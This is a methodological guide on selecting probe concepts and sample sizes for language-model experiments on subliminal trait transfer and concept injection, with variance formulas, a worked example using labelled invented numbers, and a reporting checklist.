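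*The Generalizability Crisis* (Yarkoni, 2022) argues that the problem goes well beyond stimuli. Researchers also want their conclusions to hold for other tasks, instructions and laboratories, but they rarely include this variation in their statistics. In one of the paper's examples, a replication showed more than 2,000 participants the same video of a robbery. The large sample allowed a precise estimate of that video's effect but gave no information about the effects of other videos. In experiments on language models, the same problem would apply to the wording of the questions, the training settings and the model itself, so testing 50 animals in one model can't show what would happen in another.

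### How many concepts and how many runs?

A simple model makes the trade-off between concepts and runs explicit. The effect measured for concept *i* in run *j* is

effect(*i*, *j*) = *μ* + *c*(*i*) + *r*(*i*, *j*)

where *μ* is the average effect over all the concepts of interest, *c* is how far a particular concept departs from that average, and *r* is the random variation between runs. With *k* concepts and *n* runs of each, the average contains *k* independent values of *c* and *k* × *n* independent values of *r*. Its variance is therefore

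variance of the mean effect = (concept variance ÷ *k*) + (run variance ÷ (*k* × *n*))

The standard error is the square root of this. Using the standard deviations from the dragon example, 20 points between concepts and 5 between runs, five runs on one concept give

√(400 ÷ 1 + 25 ÷ 5) = √405 ≈ 20.1 points

and one run on each of five concepts gives

√(400 ÷ 5 + 25 ÷ 5) = √85 ≈ 9.2 points

Both designs take five runs. Larger experiments show the same pattern:

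| Concepts | Runs per concept | Total runs | Standard error (points) | Typical 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20.1 | Can't be estimated |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 9.2 | ±26 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 20.0 | Can't be estimated |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 9.0 | ±25 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 4.1 | ±9 |

Going from 5 to 25 runs on one concept reduces the standard error by only a tenth of a point, because no number of runs can bring it below 20. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows a similar limit in psychology. When every participant responds to every stimulus, adding participants usually raises the chance of detecting an effect only toward a maximum below 100%. That maximum depends on the sample of stimuli and may be low.

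With a single concept, the experimenter also can't estimate the standard error from the data, because the runs don't show how much another concept would differ. The true standard error is 20 points, but the runs agree closely, so the experimenter would probably report one or two. With five concepts, the experimenter can estimate the standard error, but the margin of error is wide because an estimate based on only five values is itself uncertain.

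The formula can also be used to plan how many concepts to test. With one run per concept and the same standard deviations, a standard error of five points requires 17 concepts. An 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 15 points also requires about 17, and an effect of ten points requires about 36. Measures that vary more require more concepts. In the injection experiments by Macar and colleagues, detection rates had a standard deviation of about 33 points across concepts, so a standard error of five points would require about 44 concepts.

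Preparing a new concept also takes resources, for example to measure its associations. But with the standard deviations used here, two runs per concept are more efficient than one only if preparing a concept takes more than 32 times the resources of a training run. Repeated runs become more worthwhile if results vary more between runs on the same concept than between concepts, so it is useful to estimate both standard deviations in a pilot with at least two runs on each of several concepts.

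#### What counts as a run

The formula assumes that runs are independent, which requires repeating everything that could vary by chance. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, the five students per trait differed only in their random seeds and shared one dataset, so the variance is

((concept variance + dataset variance) ÷ *k*) + (seed variance ÷ (*k* × *n*))

If every run for a concept uses the same dataset, differences between datasets can look like differences between concepts. When Qwen named the elephant less often after training on elephant data, the cause could have been the choice of elephant or that particular set of numbers. Running more seeds on the same numbers wouldn't distinguish these explanations, but generating a new dataset for each run would.

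Van der Weijden and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals from the five seeds and don't adjust them for the number of targets. They warn against reading the interval for one target as an independent significance test. Instead, they treat each target as one replication of a broader claim about transfer, which is consistent with regarding concepts as a sample.

#### Comparing kinds of concept

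Comparing two categories takes more concepts than measuring one, because both averages are uncertain. With six politicians, ten animals and a standard deviation of 20 points between concepts, the difference between the categories has a standard error of about ten points, even with unlimited runs.

Many comparisons concern a property that varies by degree, such as baseline rate. An experimenter might divide the candidates into low and high groups, draw matched lists from each and compare them with a *t*-test. Liben-Nowell and colleagues did this 5,000 times with their spoken words, choosing lists without regard to the results. Word frequency and the number of similar-sounding words both affect recognition in the full set, but the effect of frequency was significant in only 73% of the pairs of lists, and the effect of similar-sounding words in only 54%. A third property, how many of those similar-sounding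 words also sound like one another, had no detectable effect in the full set, although earlier experiments with matched lists had reported one. Its effect was significant in 105 of the 5,000 pairs, 64 in one direction and 41 in the other.

The *t*-tests missed real effects about two to three times as often as regressions that used each word's actual value instead of its group, even though both used the same words. Regression on words drawn at random did almost as well as regression on matched lists. An experimenter studying how baseline rate affects transfer would therefore do better to draw animals from the whole range of baseline rates and treat the rate as a continuous variable than to compare "common" with "rare" animals.

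### A few chosen concepts or a large sample

Uri Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis disagree with much of this tradition. In the blog post *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025), which introduces their joint paper, Simonsohn argues that researchers should choose stimuli to ensure that they work for the hypothesized reason. For 60 years, he says, researchers have instead tried to make the average effect of the chosen stimuli resemble that of the stimuli they left out. On this view, five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough, and the pattern across them matters more than their average.

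Simonsohn's first example is a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret if the secret act was intentional. Participants read 20 pairs of stories, and the averages for the two versions were 2.55 and 3.20, a highly significant difference. A plot of the individual pairs showed that nearly half had no clear effect. The largest effect came from a story in which a man cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suggests that participants may have wanted to reveal the secret to help him, which has little to do with punishing intentional acts. The smallest effect, in the opposite direction, came from a story about surprising someone with opera tickets, which few people would consider wrong.

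To make a stimulus plot for concepts, the experimenter arranges them in order of their effects, with a confidence interval for each, and adds a line showing how much variation to expect if all the true effects were equal. The line slopes because chance alone would put some concepts ahead of others. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points and each concept gets one run, the highest and lowest of ten concepts with the same true effect would typically differ by about 15 points. With five runs each, they would differ by about 7. Repeated runs add little to the precision of the average, but they make it much easier to see which concepts behave differently.

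*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* also proposes Mix-and-Match, a selection method that divides the possible stimuli into groups and samples from each in a reproducible way. An experimenter could, for example, draw two pets, two farm animals, two wild mammals and two birds at random. The grouping prevents a chance draw of eight mammals, and the random sampling keeps the experimenter from picking favorites.

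The main objection to small sets is that they can miss exceptions. If one animal in five transfers backwards, a random set of five has a 33% chance of including none of these, and a set of ten has an 11% chance. If researchers choose the animals deliberately, these chances are hard to calculate because the animals no longer represent a defined population. Researchers may also invent explanations for whichever concepts end up at the extremes of the plot. Simonsohn calls the explanations for the stories speculation, and a new experiment would have to test them.

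*Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations suggesting that detecting small effects may require more than 100 stimuli. That figure applies to research on how differences between stimuli affect people's responses, as in a study of whether rare animals transfer better than common ones. An experiment that tests whether a manipulation has a large effect on most concepts needs far fewer.

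The two positions are also closer than Simonsohn's account suggests, since Wells and Windschitl had already argued that varying the stimuli helps identify the cause of an effect. To isolate the cause, an experimenter can first exclude every concept with an association that could explain the result, then draw at random from the rest so that the result generalizes. The conclusion applies to the concepts that passed the screening, and the stimulus plot shows whether the effect is consistent across them. Five to ten concepts are enough to look for a large, consistent effect, but they give only a rough estimate of its average size when concepts vary by 20 points, as the table of standard errors shows.

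### Percentage points or log-odds

The choice of effect measure can change which concepts seem to respond most, as it did for the dog and the otter in the earlier invented example. In van der Weijden and colleagues' replication, the difference between 0.06% of answers naming Donald Trump in the control student and about 78% in the trained one is a gain of 78 percentage points and a log-odds ratio of about 8.6, where

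log-odds ratio = ln[*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀ ÷ (1 − *p*₀)]

and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the rates for the control and trained students. A politician who rose from 11% to 89% would also gain 78 points, but with a log-odds ratio of only 4.2.

Log-odds are worth considering because adding a fixed amount to a token's score changes its log-odds by the same amount whatever the baseline. A language model gives every possible next token a score *z*, and a token's odds are *e* to the power *z*, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all other tokens. If a manipulation adds *b* to the score of " dog" and leaves the other scores alone, it multiplies the odds of " dog" by *e* to the power *b*, which raises the log-odds by exactly *b*. Real training changes the other scores too, and averaging over different prompts breaks the exact relation, so this is only an approximation.

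Log-odds are very sensitive to errors in small baselines. A rate of 0.06% in 5,000 answers means that three answers named Trump. That count is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 0.18%. Over that range, the log-odds ratio falls from about 10.3 to 7.6, while the gain stays at 78 percentage points.

If the control student never names the target, the log-odds ratio is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to both the count of target answers and the count of other answers in each condition. With this correction, a target that goes from 0 to 10 of 5,000 answers has a log-odds ratio of about 3.0, the same as one that goes from 20% to 84% of answers. Someone using the model would hardly notice the first change. Reading exact probabilities avoids zero counts, but the log-odds ratio can still be the same for changes that differ in practical importance.

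Percentage points are therefore better for describing how much a model's answers change, and log-odds are better for comparing how strongly a manipulation affected concepts with different baselines. The choice matters less with matched concepts, because if they all start at the same rate, both measures rank them in the same order, though the distances between them differ.

Rotation is no substitute for this, because it cancels a fixed advantage only on the scale where the manipulation adds the same amount to every concept. If training multiplies the odds of both dogs and otters by ten, rotation gives them equal effects in log-odds, but the effect in percentage points is still larger for dogs. The experimenter should choose the main measure before seeing the results and report each concept's rates before and after the manipulation, so that readers can calculate the effect on the other scale.

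## A worked selection from candidate list to report

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a preference for an animal passes through number sequences in an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. All numbers in this example are invented, except those from a named source. Before measuring anything, the experimenter writes down the candidates, the rule for each exclusion, how many animals to draw and the seed for the random draw. The 60 candidates are 40 animals that people often name in category norms and 20 that the model lists when asked for less common ones.

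### Names of several tokens: 60 animals become 38

A chat model usually begins a one-word reply with a capital letter and no space, so the experimenter checks how the tokenizer splits "Otter" rather than " otter". The experimenter removes the twenty-two names that take more than one token, including "Hippopotamus" and "Chinchilla".

This step removes more animals than any other. It's also the easiest to skip, because the experimenter could multiply the probabilities of a name's tokens instead. Keeping it simplifies the measurements and makes the names more alike, but most of the remaining animals are familiar ones, so the result will provide little evidence about rare animals.

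### Baselines outside the band: 38 become 27

The experimenter averages each animal's exact probability over 50 questions and keeps the animals whose average is between 0.2% and 5%. The lower limit makes a fall detectable, and the upper limit leaves room for a rise and excludes very popular animals, whose rates are unstable.

| Animal | Baseline rate (invented) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 21% | Remove |
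| Dolphin | 12% | Remove |
| Elephant | 9% | Remove |
| Cat | 6% | Remove |
| Penguin | 3.9% | Keep |
| Frog | 0.4% | Keep |
| Toad | 0.03% | Remove |

Four animals are above the band and seven are below it, so the conclusion will not cover the animals the model mentions most often or those it almost never mentions.

The same rule would produce a different list in another model. Blank and colleagues report how often five sizes of Qwen2.5 named the cat before any training. The rates were 2.7%, 17.7%, 8.2%, 2.0% and 1.4%, from the smallest model to the largest. The cat would pass this rule in three of the five sizes.

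### Links to numbers or to the outcome: 27 become 23

The experimenter tests each animal's association with numbers in both directions. A student could learn about octopuses from an ordinary association only if octopuses suggest eights and eights suggest octopuses, so the experimenter removes any animal whose ratios in the table both exceed 1.5.

| Animal | Number | Number's rate after the animal ÷ usual rate | Animal's rate after the number ÷ usual rate | Decision |
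|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | 8 | 3.1 | 2.4 | Remove |
| Spider | 8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Remove |
| Swan | 7 | 1.8 | 1.0 | Keep |

The swan suggests sevens, perhaps because of the seven swans in the Christmas carol, but sevens don't suggest the swan.

The outcome measure rules out two more animals, the bear and the fly, because it counts any reply that contains the animal's name. "I can't bear to choose" would count as choosing the bear, and "I would love to fly" as choosing the fly. Counting only one-word replies would allow both to stay on the list. But in the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, about half of the replies from Qwen's animal students were not valid answers, so a stricter count could discard a lot of data.

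The four animals removed included the last invertebrates on the list (the octopus, the spider and the fly), so the experiment now covers only vertebrates.

### Failure in the steering pilot: 23 become 18

The experimenter steers the untreated model towards each of the 23 animals at several strengths and asks it to name its favorite animal. Tang and colleagues chose the layer and strength on one set of prompts and measured the effect on another, so that a setting that did well by chance on the first set wouldn't inflate the result.

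Very strong steering can make a model name the animal in reply to almost any question. Blank and colleagues therefore also asked negative questions, such as "What's your least favorite animal?" For each animal, they reported the highest rate at which the model named it as its favorite, counting only steering settings where the model named it in fewer than 10% of answers to the negative questions. The experimenter adopts that limit and also requires the favorite rate to rise by at least ten percentage points.

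| Animal | Baseline rate | Highest rate within the limit | Rate as least favorite | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 3.9% | 72% | 2% | Keep |
| Snake | 1.3% | 14% | 6% | Keep |
| Giraffe | 1.1% | 6% | 9% | Remove |
| Frog | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | Remove |

At a higher strength, the model named the giraffe as its favorite 44% of the time but also as its least favorite 38% of the time, so the vector was making the model mention giraffes rather than prefer them. The goat, the rabbit and the crow fail too.

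This exclusion changes the claim more than the others do. The LessWrong post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* recommends giving each trait to a model directly and rejecting any trait that doesn't change the model's behavior. That is clearly reasonable for a system prompt, but the steering pilot is stricter, because the goat teacher may name goats every time even though the goat vector has no effect. Excluding the goat for that reason removes an animal that probably won't transfer, which raises the average result and limits the experimenter's conclusions to steerable animals.

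As a small check to reduce this drawback, the experimenter picks two of the five failed candidates at random, the frog and the goat, and trains a student for each anyway.

### Grouping and drawing twelve animals

Zhao and Zhong divided their 30 animals into six taxonomic or ecological groups. The experimenter does the same with the remaining 18 and draws two from each group, using the seed recorded at the start.

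| Group | Animals that passed | Drawn | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild canines | Wolf, fox | Wolf, fox | 100% |
| Big cats | Lion, leopard, panther | Lion, panther | 67% |
| Water mammals | Otter, whale, walrus | Otter, whale | 67% |
| Birds | Owl, eagle, swan, penguin, raven | Owl, penguin | 40% |
| Hoofed animals | Horse, deer, zebra | Horse, zebra | 67% |
| Reptiles | Turtle, snake | Turtle, snake | 100% |

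The claim can still cover every animal that passed, because each had a known chance of selection. But the chances were unequal, so a plain average gives each canine more weight than each bird. There are also no reserve canines or reptiles to use if a teacher fails to adopt its trait.

If results vary between animals by about 20 percentage points, twelve animals give roughly an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 18 points. An experimenter who expected a smaller effect would need to relax one of the exclusions.

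### Training and rotation

The experimenter trains two students for each animal, each on a separately generated set of numbers, and adds four control students. The control students' teachers have a system prompt about loving animals that doesn't name a specific animal, similar to the prompt "You love two colors" that Zhao and Zhong gave a control teacher. These controls guard against the possibility that any prompt about love changes the numbers.

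Two more students learn from teachers that hate the wolf and the penguin. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) shows why this is useful. When teachers loved owls or the color crimson, their students named owls as their favorite in 9% of answers and crimson in 65%. When the teachers hated them, the rates were 0% and 3%, yet the students still gave both a higher log-probability than the untrained model did. These results suggest that the students picked up the preference, which showed in their sampled answers, and also the topic, which showed in the log-probabilities.

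With the frog and the goat, this makes 32 students. Van der Weijden and colleagues report an average of just under half an hour per run, so all 32 would take about 16 hours on a consumer graphics card.

The rotation compares each animal's own students with students trained on other animals' numbers. The original trait-transfer study included a similar condition. Van der Weijden and colleagues left it out of their replication, noting that its rates were near zero for all but one or two animals. The condition is worth keeping because readers would want to know about those one or two animals.

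For each animal, the experimenter calculates

gain = rate in its own students − average rate in students trained for the other five groups

and looks separately at the students trained for its relative, such as the fox students for the wolf.

| Animal (invented results) | Own students | Students from other groups | Gain in points | Relative's students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 61% | 4% | 57 | 9% |
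| Wolf | 46% | 3% | 43 | 19% |
| Lion | 38% | 4% | 34 | 22% |
| Owl | 34% | 3% | 31 | 4% |
| Whale | 23% | 2% | 21 | 3% |
| Panther | 17% | 1% | 16 | 3% |
| Turtle | 15% | 2% | 13 | 2% |
| Otter | 8% | 2% | 6 | 2% |
| Fox | 9% | 4% | 5 | 6% |
| Zebra | 4% | 1% | 3 | 1% |
| Snake | 3% | 1% | 2 | 1% |
| Horse | 1% | 4% | −3 | 4% |

The average gain is 19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 31. Weighting each group by the number of animals that passed raises the average to 22, because the birds did well. Of the five animals that failed steering, the frog gained nothing and the goat gained one point. If the other three are similar, the average for all 23 animals that reached the pilot would be about 17 points. Screening animals with the pilot therefore raised the estimate, but the effect doesn't depend on that screening.

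Runs on the same animal differ by about five points, so with two runs, a change of less than about seven points could be due to chance. Five of the twelve animals changed by less than that, including the horse, whose small fall is not evidence of backward transfer.

The last column shows that the fox students name the wolf in 19% of answers, 16 points above its usual rate, while the fox gained only five points. The fox data seems to have taught a preference for wolves, which the gains alone would not show. The effect is milder in the panther students, where the lion gained slightly more than the panther in percentage points but less in log-odds.

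*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* recommends the same layout of targets and answers. It fits a linear model with an effect for each student, an effect for each trait, and one extra term for the cells where the two match. In an experiment with three writing topics in a small model, that term was 0.149, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.061 to 0.238. But the calculation treats individual evaluations as the observations, so the interval applies only to those three topics. For twelve animals, an interval based on the twelve gains is safer. The post also suggests scoring only some of the cells to save computing time, which helps when each trait needs its own questions. Here one set of answers covers every animal, so leaving cells out wouldn't save any.

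The experimenter can conclude that, in this model, number sequences pass on preferences for many familiar vertebrates that have moderate baselines and respond to steering. The preference rises by about 20 points on average, but it barely changes for some animals, and the student may acquire a preference for a related animal instead.

### What a study of one animal would have reported

Suppose another researcher had chosen the dog because everyone knows it. The control students name it in 21% of answers and the dog students in 15%. After five consistent runs, the researcher would probably report that animal preferences don't pass through numbers, or even that they reverse. A study of the penguin would have reported an increase from 4% to 61%. Both measurements could be accurate but misleading about animals in general. A researcher who drew one of the twelve animals at random would have had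 a 42% chance of picking one with no clear gain.

Published results for a real model differ just as much. Blank and colleagues trained six Qwen2.5-7B students on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, and the students named the cat in 67.7% of answers, compared with 2.0% for the untrained model. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested the dog in the same model, and their student named it less often than the control student did. The two studies used different training settings, so the choice of animal may not explain the whole difference, but a reader who saw only one result would have a very different idea of the phenomenon from a reader who saw only the other.

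### The same selection for concept injection

If the experimenter instead injects a concept and asks the model to name it, the number links no longer matter, and the octopus and the spider can go back on the list. Instead of the favorite-animal baseline, the experimenter needs a pilot that injects other words and records the model's default guesses. The experimenter would probably still exclude the dog, since Lederman and Mahowald found it among the three most common wrong guesses in both of their models.

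The steering pilot serves as a control rather than a filter, because steering can make a model say a word it hasn't detected. Rotation also provides the trials needed to correct for guessing.

Injection requires no training, so there is little reason to stop at twelve concepts. If detection rates have a standard deviation of 33 points across concepts, as in Gemma-3-27B, the standard error of the mean rate is 9.5 points with twelve concepts and 4.3 with 60. To support a conclusion about concepts in general, the 60 should be nouns of many kinds, not only animals. Lederman and Mahowald calculate detection rates only from coherent replies, so an experimenter who follows them should also report the number of coherent replies for each concept.

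The model can also choose from a list of options instead of naming the concept freely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran a test with nine concepts, keeping the visible conversation identical with and without an injection. The model's choices carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, depending on the prompt. The maximum is 3.17 bits with nine options but 3.58 with twelve, so raw figures from the two designs wouldn't be directly comparable.

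### Warning signs in a published study

| Warning sign | How it can mislead | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Only one concept | The result may be peculiar to that concept | Repeat the experiment with five to ten others drawn at random from a stated pool |
| No baseline, or a baseline from another model | The model may have given the answer anyway | Ask the untreated model the study's exact questions |
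| No comparison concepts | A general shift can look specific | Count related and unrelated concepts in the saved answers of treated and control models |
| The target is also the default guess | Correct answers may be lucky | Count how often the model gives that name when another concept is the target |
| The concept's meaning implies the outcome | An ordinary association can look like an effect | Score the untreated model's text about the concept with the same measure |
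| Selection after seeing results | Failures disappear from the average | Compare the published concepts with a dated plan or, if there is none, test a new random draw |
| Only an average | Opposite effects can cancel out | Plot every concept with its confidence interval |
| Many refusals or invalid answers | A change in format can look like a change in preference | Recalculate the rates among valid answers |
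| A replication with the original concepts | It repeats any peculiarity of the first set | Draw a new and preferably larger set |

How much a warning sign matters depends on the claim. A study of one concept, if it has a baseline and a control, can show that transfer is possible, but not that it is common or that animals transfer better than trees. The cat result from Blank and colleagues is good evidence that transfer is possible.

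Missing comparisons, missing plots and invalid answers are often the easiest problems to resolve, because readers can recalculate the results if the researchers have published every answer. The hardest problem to resolve is when researchers choose which traits to report after seeing the results, because the published data usually leaves out the other traits. The LessWrong post warns that transfer fails often enough to tempt researchers to concentrate on the traits that worked.

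### What to report

*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* describes the usual selection of stimuli in psychology as unsystematic, undocumented and irreproducible. A short record of how the stimuli were chosen makes the selection reproducible and makes it easy to spot when the selection was unsystematic.

Results for each concept deserve as much space as the average. Simonsohn reanalyzed a study in which participants chose partners from photographs. On average, participants chose Black partners 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other, so expansive poses seemed to make no difference for them. But pose had a significant effect for about half of the individual partners. Participants chose one man 47% of the time in a constricted pose and only 13% in an expansive one.

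A report on a study that uses probe concepts should include:

- **Candidate pool:** every concept considered and where the list came from.
- **Exclusion rules:** each threshold, when the researchers set it, which concepts it removed, and the seed of any random draw.
- **Baselines:** the rate of every candidate in each model, including both teacher and student if they differ.
- **Concepts tried:** all of them, including those that failed a pilot or showed no effect.
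- **Prompts:** the exact wording used for selection, training and measurement, with the sampling settings.
- **Results per concept:** rates before and after the manipulation, in treated and control models, with the number of runs and valid answers.
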